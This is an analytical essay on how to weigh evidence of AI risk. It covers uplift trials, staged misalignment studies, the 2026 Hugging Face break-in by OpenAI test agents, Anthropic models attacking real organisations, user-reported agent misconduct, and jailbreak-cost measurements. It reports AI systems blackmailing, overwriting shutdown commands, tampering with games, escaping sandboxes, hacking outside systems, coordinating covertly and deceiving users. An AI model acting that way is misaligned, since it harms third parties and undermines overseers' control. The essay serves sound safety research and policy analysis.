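Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand the risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. Casper and colleagues quote this as an example of a standard of evidence that could lead governments to neglect some risks.

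Casado's demand helps avoid a real mistake, because showing that a chatbot will describe a dangerous pathogen proves little if an encyclopaedia describes it too. OpenAI found that people could get detailed information about biological threats online without AI, but bioterrorism has been rare. If information was never the main obstacle, a rule that only stopped chatbots from repeating it would do little for safety and would hinder students and doctors. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools.

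However, some marginal risks are too small for any feasible trial to detect but still large enough to matter. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack that does $1 trillion of damage is 0.1%, and AI raises it by a tenth, to 0.11%. The added loss averages $100 million a year. If AI did this by raising attackers' success rate from 5% to 5.5%, a trial would need about 31,000 people per group to detect the change. A government that required such proof before acting would never act, even if the risk were real.

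Small increases in danger can also compound. If each new model raises attackers' chance of success by a tenth over the last, ten models multiply it by 1.1^10, or about 2.6. A regulator who compared each model only with its predecessor would see only a small increase each time.

Developers do make such comparisons. The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of whether its new model, Beam, gave novices more help than an existing model, Kimi K3, in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The participants did no laboratory work. Reflection acknowledged that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, but concluded that neither model offered novices material help. A trial that small could easily miss a real effect. Even if Beam helped no more than Kimi K3, that would not show how much either model helps novices beyond what they could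 find on the internet.

Reflection's comparison is still relevant to its own decision, because withholding Beam would do little to stop an attacker if anyone can already use an equally capable model. But every developer can make the same comparison with the model released before its own, so the total danger can grow even though each decision looks harmless. For open models, a comparison on the day of release may also miss later danger, because users can retrain the model or connect it to new tools.

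Governments could reduce the problem by also comparing each generation of models with a fixed baseline, such as what people can do with the internet and no AI. This is becoming harder now that search engines include AI. Active Site had to block AI tools on its participants' devices and network, and four people in the internet-only group still reported occasionally using AI. With a fixed baseline, ten successive increases of 10% would show up as one large increase, which a trial of realistic size might detect, though small effects would be no easier to detect in a single trial.

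## AI systems that break their instructions, in tests and in real use

Loss of control could happen without a malicious user, so uplift studies provide little evidence about it. The evidence comes from AI systems that have disobeyed or exceeded their instructions. Some did so in staged demonstrations, where researchers write a scenario that encourages misbehavior. Others did so when a test went wrong and they took actions nobody had planned, or during ordinary work for customers.

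A staged demonstration can show that a system is able to blackmail someone, but not how often it would do so in a real office. When a test goes wrong, the victims are real, but the conditions are often unusual. For example, the testers may have told the system to hack something and removed its safeguards. Ordinary use is the most realistic setting, but most customers give AI agents little power to do serious damage, and nobody systematically records what the agents do.

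### Staged demonstrations

In 2025 Anthropic published a study of what it called "agentic misalignment". A model handled a fictional company's email, which showed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. In 96% of runs, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes other experiments of this kind. In one, researchers had models play chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 8%. In another, researchers interrupted models that were solving maths problems and asked them to shut down. The models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to.

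Summerfield and the other 11 researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird", which seemed to be a new phrase. The psychologist Herb Terrace then documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs begging for an orange. After Terrace published these results, funding for such research disappeared.

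Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdotes in AI research. For example, in an often-cited story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to the worker to get past a test that blocks bots, but a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf.

Many of the experiments also lack a control condition. The models in the shutdown experiment had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to shut down. A control could give a model conflicting instructions about something harmless, such as which dessert to recommend. If the model was inconsistent just as often, the original result might only mean that models handle contradictions inconsistently. The blackmail study has a different weakness. Its scenario, as Anthropic acknowledged, put strong pressure on the model and closed off other ways of reaching its goal. The 96%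 blackmail rate therefore applies only to that scenario, and the rate in real offices could be close to zero.

These are good reasons to doubt claims about AI systems' motives and about how often they would misbehave elsewhere. But some behaviour is dangerous whatever its cause. A system that overwrote a shutdown command because its instructions conflicted would still be running, and people often give conflicting instructions. Summerfield and colleagues also compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster without being inclined to commit crimes offstage. But an AI agent playing a hacker could do real harm if it has a working internet connection.

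### Models that recognise tests

The evaluation gap arises partly because testers cannot anticipate every situation a system will meet, and partly because models can recognise tests. The more often models recognise tests, the weaker a good result is as evidence of how they will behave in real use.

Suppose a dangerous model misbehaves in 20% of the runs it treats as real and in none of those it recognises as tests. If it never recognises a test, it has only about a 1% chance of behaving well in all of 20 test runs (0.8^20), so 20 clean runs are nearly 90 times as likely from a safe model as from this one. If it recognises 90% of the tests, it misbehaves in only 2% of test runs, and its chance of passing all 20 rises to 67%. The clean runs are then only 1.5 times as likely from a safe model, so they provide very little evidence of safety.

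A bad result may also be less alarming if the model recognised the test, because a model that treats a scenario as fiction may do things in it that it would not do in reality. A variant of the blackmail study provides some evidence against this explanation for the blackmail. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was a test, the model used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it wrote that the situation was a test. If what the model wrote is a fair guide to how it treated each run, the tests it recognised made it look safer than it was.

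Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat real use as a test. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, found cases in which Google's Gemini did this with a user's genuine request. An agent that treats a real task as an exercise may do real damage.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It had reduced their safeguards and meant to keep the models off the internet, but they got online and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again*, they also entered four other organisations.

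The known harm was modest. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents obtained limited private data and login details from Hugging Face, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. The break-in did not affect OpenAI's customers. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face had to rebuild some of its machines but found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets.

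The agents were looking for answers to the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems. Most of the agents already had the answers, but they had read online that the graders would also check the method. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

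The agents' behaviour looks more like extreme cheating in an exam than a bid for power. However, they were supposed to work separately, and some stopped their own tasks to gain access and gather information for the group. Some also wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, but carried on.

OpenAI was slow to notice what its agents were doing. In late May, one of its teams saw agents passing messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the message board. Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI then halted the tests and restricted access to the model mainly responsible. Its ability to do this shows that it had not permanently lost control, but for about two months the agents did things that nobody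 in charge understood.

### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. It found a fourth in August. In September, Anthropic reported that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts had found no others as serious.

In all four cases, Anthropic had asked a model to find secret information on a fictional target's computer. It told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave the model access to the real internet. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An early version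 of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon the task.

An unreleased research model also broke into outside accounts, but it stopped when it identified them as real. It may have stopped by chance. When Anthropic re-ran it from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack most of the time.

Anthropic changed its mind about the causes. In July it described the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly described the internet as a simulation. It then edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, without the preceding task, and they were much more likely to identify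 the systems as real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that Anthropic itself had relied too heavily on the model's own account.

Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since built one, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did similar things about 30% of the time.

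The newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The 30% may therefore overstate how often they would do so on the real internet. But Mythos 5 had written the same thing while it attacked real systems, so the newer models' remarks are not enough reason to dismiss the result.

### Tens of thousands of events

On 26 September, Mills reported in *Scoop* (Axios, 2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of events in which models had acted in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic. In cases already public, OpenAI's agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breached an Australian government website.

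Most of the events are not known to have caused real-world harm. The total includes failed attempts and some events from tests in which the companies were trying to make models misbehave. Few of the events would count as incidents, and many may not even have been near misses.

The total is also hard to interpret without knowing how many runs produced it. Mills gives the example of Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to escape from a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. A model that was 100 times less likely to try would produce the same number in 100 million runs. Companies that test more will find more events, so if regulators judged them by their totals, a company could look safer by testing less.

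Rates can also mislead. The UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Digital Trends reported that these came from 122 test runs, or about 16 per 100 runs. Anthropic's first search found three break-ins in 141,006 runs, a rate more than 7,000 times lower.

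That does not mean the institute's tests made models 7,000 times more dangerous, because the institute counted unauthorised actions of any kind, while Anthropic counted only break-ins at outside organisations. Many of Anthropic's runs may also have given the model no reason to leave the test. The Opus 5.5 figure has the opposite problem, because it comes from tasks the model could not solve without escaping. A rate is most useful when readers know how often the system had both a reason and an opportunity to break the rules.

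### Reports from ordinary users

The Loss of Control Observatory, a project backed by the British government, looks for misbehaviour outside tests. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, runs it by searching the social network X for posts in which people share their exchanges with AI systems. Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected 3.4 million posts and used language models to remove jokes, ordinary errors and duplicates, which left 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026.

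A language model scored each case from 0 to 9 for how strongly it suggested scheming (covertly pursuing aims that users or developers did not intend) or related behaviour. Cases needed a score of at least 5 to qualify, and 516 of the 698 that qualified scored exactly 5. None scored 9, and the only one to score 8 involved an agent that had submitted code to a widely used software project. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him.

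Most of the harm was minor or reversible, but one agent deleted a system that held two and a half years of students' submissions, and another wiped a drive containing years of photographs. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) described a later case in Australia, where an agent got its user into a popular gym class by removing another person from the waiting list. The Observatory calls such cases "loss of control" incidents, but the user could still switch the agent off.

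Monthly cases rose from 65 to 319 over the five months, while posts that seemed to report scheming, whatever their quality, rose by only 70%. More discussion of scheming is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase. Greater use of AI might explain it, because several companies released new agents during those months. The Observatory, like the incident databases, has no record of how much people used them.

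The later figures do not suggest a steady rise either. Eastern Eye reported more than 300 cases in July, almost twice as many as in June. June therefore had a little over 150, about half the number in the month to 12 March. Unless the Observatory changed its methods, the count fell in the spring or early summer and then recovered. News of the break-in at Hugging Face may also have encouraged people to post in July.

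The true number of cases is almost certainly higher, since most people who see an agent misbehave will not post about it on X. Some of the posts may also be fake or mistaken. But one objection to the laboratory studies does not apply to the Observatory's cases, because nobody designed these situations to make a model misbehave. The cases are good evidence that AI agents sometimes ignore instructions and deceive their users during normal work, though they can't be used to estimate reliably how often this happens.

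### Engineering failures or early warnings

In the editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, republished by The Korea Times, Bloomberg's editors blamed the break-ins on oversight and engineering flaws that companies can correct with known security practices, and called for "prudence more than panic". Experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) also pointed to preventable weaknesses in the test environments.

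An essay in Breakthrough Journal sets out this view in more detail. During training, OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded cheating. It then gave the agents impossible tasks and huge computing budgets in a poorly secured sandbox, with the usual safeguards switched off. The essay argues that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models that have reasonable safeguards. It compares the break-ins to test flights, in which pilots push a prototype to its limits to find out where it fails.

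Much of this is right. Anthropic believes its four cases would not have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet. But the tests affected people outside the companies, and the companies did not know at the time that their tests had gone wrong. Two of the models in Anthropic's cases, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, were production models, although they ran without their normal safeguards.

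OpenAI itself called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot". The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* identified a worrying combination of behaviours across the summer's cases, including deception and the unauthorised acquisition of resources. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards, according to an Associated Press story on Boston 25 News. A year without such a takeover would not prove him wrong, because companies may have spent that extra time.

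The two views are partly compatible. A mistake in the set-up explains how Claude reached the internet, but not why it attacked real companies once there. But the break-ins give little reason to prefer one view over the other, because skilled hacking agents with strong incentives and weak barriers would probably have broken into something whether or not the danger was growing.

Future evidence should be more informative. If poor containment is the whole problem, break-ins should become rare once companies secure their tests, and new models should be no more likely than old ones to break out when they can. If the danger is growing, new models should break the rules more often under the same conditions, or get past stronger barriers.

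The early results are mixed. Anthropic's newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the same exercise. But OpenAI found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe its systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI later paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

### Whether small accidents predict large ones

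In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed that for every serious injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without any injury. Safety managers later drew these numbers as a pyramid. Many concluded that they could prevent the accidents at the top by reducing those at the bottom.

Critics point out that Heinrich's original records are lost, so nobody can check the ratio. They also argue that serious accidents often have different causes from minor ones. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. An independent panel found that BP had mistaken its improving rate of personal injuries for a sign that its refineries were safe from explosions and fires. The injury rate covered accidents such as slips and falls and did not measure the condition of the equipment.

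There is no reason to expect Heinrich's ratio to hold for AI. If it did, 15,000 harmless escape attempts would imply 50 serious accidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues make a more modest comparison with aviation, where reports of near misses provide early warning of wider problems. This works because a near miss between two aircraft has much the same causes as a collision. Similarly, a small AI failure is a useful warning if it has the same causes as a large one would.

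An agent that wipes a whole drive when asked to clear some temporary files has probably misunderstood the request. Better models should make fewer such mistakes, although each mistake could do more damage if people trust the models with more important systems. It is a different problem when an agent is blocked from deleting files and looks for another way to delete them, because a more capable agent would be better at getting around the restriction. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that the more severe harms in their collection could come from misunderstandings, so a rising total might not mean that agents are trying to get around restrictions more often.

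American nuclear regulators use a method that does not need a fixed ratio. When some of a reactor's safety equipment fails, they estimate the probability that the remaining equipment would also have failed, leading to damage to the core. The same reasoning for AI might run as follows:

expected catastrophes = escape attempts × chance of success × chance of avoiding detection × chance of then causing a catastrophe

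Each chance assumes that the previous step has happened. With 15,000 attempts and chances of 1 in 100, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.0015. If each chance is ten times higher, the expected number is 1.5. Nobody has good figures for any step in the AI calculation, whereas nuclear engineers can base their estimates on tests of pumps and valves. The steps may also be linked, since a system good at escaping may be good at avoiding detection.

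Even without those figures, a detailed account of one near miss can be more useful than a large count of incidents, because it shows which protections failed. In the Hugging Face incident, the barrier between the agents and the internet failed, and so did early detection. The agents did not prevent OpenAI from shutting them down, and there is no sign that they tried. An attempt to prevent shutdown in ordinary use would be much stronger evidence of a growing danger than many more sandbox escapes.

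## Whether safeguards and rules reduce the risk

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI cut off internet access for the computers on which it trains its most capable models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), teams of its own strongest models now try to break out, so that engineers can find weaknesses first. If the models keep failing, the barrier probably works against models like them. Those failures would not show whether the barrier makes a catastrophe less likely, and even a large risk does not justify a measure that doesn't reduce it.

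### Efficacy and effectiveness

Medical researchers distinguish between a treatment's efficacy, or how well it works under test conditions, and its effectiveness, or how well it works in ordinary use. About 0.3% of women who take the contraceptive pill exactly as directed become pregnant within a year, compared with about 7% of typical users, who sometimes forget a pill. Similarly, an AI safeguard has efficacy if it stops misuse or misbehaviour in tests, and effectiveness if it reduces harm in the world.

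Catastrophes are so rare that it is almost impossible to measure how well safeguards and rules prevent them. If a rule halved the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, the probability of ten years without one would be 95%, compared with 90% if the rule did nothing. That is a likelihood ratio of only 1.05, and it would take about 600 years without a catastrophe for the ratio to reach 20. Comparing countries would not help much either, because people everywhere use the same few models, so one country's rules, or lack of them, may change the risk in other countries.

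Researchers therefore measure something more common that they expect to be linked to catastrophes, such as how often a model resorts to blackmail in a test. Doctors also rely on substitute measures, sometimes with bad results. In the 1980s, many prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but in a large trial reported in 1989, patients taking either of two such drugs died more than twice as often as patients taking a placebo.

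### Training models to behave well

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its models from blackmailing people in tests. It attributes the blackmail largely to a gap in training. Anthropic had taught its Claude 4 models good behavior mainly through conversations, and much less through tasks where they acted as agents with tools. In an unfamiliar scenario, a model seemed to fall back on what it had learned from its original training text, which included science fiction about dangerous AI. Models misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

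Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations that resembled three tests of misbehaviour, including the blackmail test. The average rate of misbehaviour across the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. With almost three times as much of this material, it fell to about 1%.

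However, training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such cases before releasing it, and the model almost never used blackmail in the test. But it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it does not reduce misalignment much but makes it harder to detect, since a badly behaved model can then score as well as a good one.

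Examples that looked less like the tests worked better. In one set, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. Training on this set matched the best earlier result with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better in an audit. The result depended on the quality of the advice. As a final step in preparing the examples, Claude revised each answer to fit its "constitution", Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

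Other studies of training on documents have had mixed results. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), working in an Anthropic research programme, found that training a model on documents about its intended behaviour before its final alignment training substantially reduced misbehaviour. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that models trained on documents about well-behaved AI systems and models trained on documents about badly behaved ones had similar scores on realistic tests. The studies used different models and documents, so both results could be right, but a regulator could not assume that a method that works for one company will work for another.

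AI agents can now develop training methods that reduce known alignment failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents worked on ten such failures, including deception and flattery. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But the agents improved their methods by trying to raise benchmark scores, so this approach helps less with failures that nobody has learned to measure.

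Anthropic's own assessment in December 2026 was more pessimistic. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The break-ins of 2026 are consistent with this. Anthropic credits methods like those in the Kutasov study with improving its models from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, yet two later models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5, attacked real organisations, though they might have behaved worse without the training. Oversight is also becoming harder, because models increasingly solve problems without writing down reasoning that people can check.

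### What safety benchmarks measure

In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their scores on tests of general ability. Their paper, *Safetywashing*, reported that scores on many of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked general ability. For example, a model can score higher on a truthfulness test about common misconceptions by knowing more facts, whether or not it is honest. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety.

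Ren and other colleagues followed this in 2025 with MASK, a test that measures honesty separately from accuracy. It establishes what a model believes, then checks whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

A benchmark can measure the right behavior but give the wrong estimate of how often it occurs. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what they are being tested for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. But models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. A test like this could help a regulator choose the safer of two models, even though it could not show how often either would ignore a warning in real use.

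Some serious failures are too rare to appear in ordinary use. OpenAI looks for them with auditor agents, which keep changing a model's task and surroundings to see whether it will misbehave. These agents have found models using other people's login details and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. Such searches can test whether safeguards would catch a failure, but cannot measure how often it would happen. Records of real use are also incomplete, because when a safeguard blocks a model, observers learn less about what it would otherwise have done.

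### Filters against misuse

Companies train their models to refuse requests for help with weapons, and they use separate filters to check requests and answers. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past these defences, and a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests.

Some safeguards have become much stronger. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert took 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the later model as in the earlier one. But the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

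FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures the strength of AI models' defences by how much it costs to break them. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it broke known jailbreaks into parts, recombined them automatically and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its method would cost more than $14,000. For Grok 4.5, it cost $58 to develop a jailbreak that worked in every field, and $24 to develop one for cyberattacks alone. A universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300.

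The $14,000 figure applies only to the attacks FAR.AI tried, and FAR.AI had held some back. For some models, people with expertise found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The cost would also not deter every group. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 13 people with nerve gas on Tokyo trains in 1995, could have paid far more.

The security company Gray Swan has tested newer models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards on chemical weapons at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both from November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding after about 12 attempts with Gemini and about 50 with GPT. A company that monitors accounts could ban the attacker before then.

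Companies are also getting better at finding jailbreaks before attackers do. Anthropic set itself the goal of building an automated system that finds weaknesses in its filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for reporting them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company has met that goal, but this is Anthropic's own assessment.

All these results concern efficacy. A filter can have high efficacy and still prevent little harm, because attackers can switch to another model. Suppose one company's filters stop 90% of attackers, but 80% of those attackers then get the same help from a competitor's model with weak safeguards. The filters have prevented only 18% of the misuse (0.9 × 0.2).

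Open models make this problem worse, because users can remove the safeguards. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute said that there had been much less progress in protecting models whose weights attackers can alter. For closed models, he attributed the improvement mainly to effort and investment, not to the models becoming more capable. If so, companies with weak safeguards could catch up, but more capable models will not automatically have better safeguards.

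Some evidence on safeguards comes from real use. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a University of Cambridge study of Boko Haram militants who used chatbots from five developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, for purposes that included designing explosive devices. The safeguards did not stop all dangerous use, but a study of people who used chatbots successfully cannot show how many others gave up after a refusal.

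### The costs of safeguards

Filters also block people with good reasons to ask. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, told The Irish Times that the information needed to make a bioweapon is also needed to make an antidote or a vaccine.

Even an accurate filter will mostly block innocent people if attackers are rare. Suppose one biology request in 100,000 is malicious, and a filter blocks 95% of malicious requests and 1% of legitimate ones. It will block more than 1,000 legitimate requests for every malicious one it stops. That may be worthwhile if the malicious request could lead to an epidemic, but the filter disrupts researchers' work every day, whether or not it ever prevents an attack.

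OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind try to reduce this drawback by vetting users and giving trusted ones access to more advanced capabilities. This should work well for an established laboratory. It may be less helpful to a student, or a small team that no well-known institution will vouch for.

Restricting an AI model can leave cybersecurity defenders without a tool for finding and repairing flaws. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government restricted it because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access worldwide the next day. The restrictions gave Anthropic a strong reason to fix the jailbreak quickly. But both defenders and attackers lost access for almost three weeks,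 and nobody can count the attacks that the restrictions prevented.

### Whether rules change what companies do

A rule can reduce harm only if it changes how companies behave and the change prevents harm that would otherwise have happened. Most monitoring does not test either condition. The United Nations panel found that few governance instruments come with evidence of their real effects. It noted that some have no measurement tools and others measure only inputs, and it warned that governance could become symbolic. Counting the safety plans that companies have published, for example, measures an input.

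Much of the evidence on companies' voluntary safety policies comes from individual decisions. OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model, paused some training and says that its stricter requirements slow releases. But it adopted those requirements after the break-in at Hugging Face, which its earlier policy had not prevented. The change may be better evidence that companies learn from embarrassing incidents than that written policies restrain them.

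Anthropic postponed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks is substantial when leading American companies are often only a few months apart. This is evidence that Anthropic will accept a real competitive disadvantage for safety. It is weaker evidence that the company's written policy caused the delay, because Anthropic was also under public pressure to slow down.

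The company has also loosened that policy. The third version dropped earlier commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the new version a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. He concluded that it depends on trust because Anthropic can change it at any time.

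Both sides can cite Anthropic's conduct. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz recounts an exchange between Amodei and a critic, Nathan Calvin. Calvin pointed to the company's heavy spending on speeding up AI research and to its weakened commitments. Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions, including strict filtering of biology requests and a delay to the Mythos model. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were costly. But Calvin and Amodei each chose their own examples, so neither list is a fair sample of the company's conduct.

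Outsiders can rarely see whether a policy affects a company's decisions, but employees can. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned and said that AI companies were not nearly careful enough. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson urged people to look "deeper than specific rules or new laws", at company culture. He is one person who left in protest, and colleagues who stayed may disagree. If he is right, companies could comply with a rule that requires safety reports without becoming more careful.

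Researchers could get better evidence by, for example, measuring how hard it is to jailbreak models from companies a rule covers and from similar companies it doesn't, both before and after the rule takes effect. If the difficulty rose much more for the covered companies' models, the rule would be a likely explanation. Researchers would still need to check whether attackers had switched to other models.

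### Safety cases

OpenAI's new requirements include safety cases. A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer divides that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For example, a company that wants its staff to use a new model might claim that the model will rarely try to escape its sandbox, that the sandbox will hold if it does, and that monitoring will detect the escape if the sandbox fails.

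This makes the reasoning easier to check, but it still requires judgement. Suppose tests suggest that the sandbox fails against one escape attempt in 100, and that monitoring misses one escape in 20. Multiplying these figures gives one undetected escape in 2,000 attempts, but this assumes that monitoring works just as well against models that can beat the sandbox. If a model skilled enough to escape can also always avoid detection, the true figure is one in 100.

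Testing the protections together helps, and OpenAI says it assesses their combined strength before a model moves to the next stage of development. However, no test can show that a safety case covers every serious way a system might fail. Developers also have to judge whether old evidence applies to a new model, and OpenAI acknowledges that evidence which justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next. Someone must also decide how much risk is acceptable, which is partly a question of values.

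Other industries have used safety cases for decades, sometimes badly. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. Many of the people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they had treated the safety case as paperwork.

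A company that wants to release a model is similarly tempted to begin with the conclusion. Outside reviewers are more likely to challenge its assumptions, but only if they can see the evidence. Amodei has proposed giving independent evaluators almost the same access to AI companies as employees have.

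## Probability estimates and expert disagreement

Whether a rule on AI is worth adopting depends partly on how likely a catastrophe would be without it. Nobody can measure that probability, and estimates of it, often called "p(doom)", vary widely. In November 2026 a Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a comparable loss of human control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors said 60% to 80%, some respondents said the risk was low, and others said nobody knew enough to give a figure, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

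### What a stated probability can mean

If an insurer gives a driver a 3% chance of an accident this year, that usually means that about 3 in 100 similar drivers had one each year in the past. Probability estimates for an AI catastrophe are not frequencies like this, because there are no past cases to count.

Analysts can also use a model to calculate a probability, for example by multiplying the chances of the steps that lead to a catastrophe, as in the calculation for escape attempts. With five steps at 50% each, the result is about 3%. At 80% per step it is about 33%, and at 20% it is about 0.03%, so a fourfold disagreement about each step becomes a thousandfold disagreement about the catastrophe. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, calculated a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but warned that averages mislead when the inputs are this uncertain.

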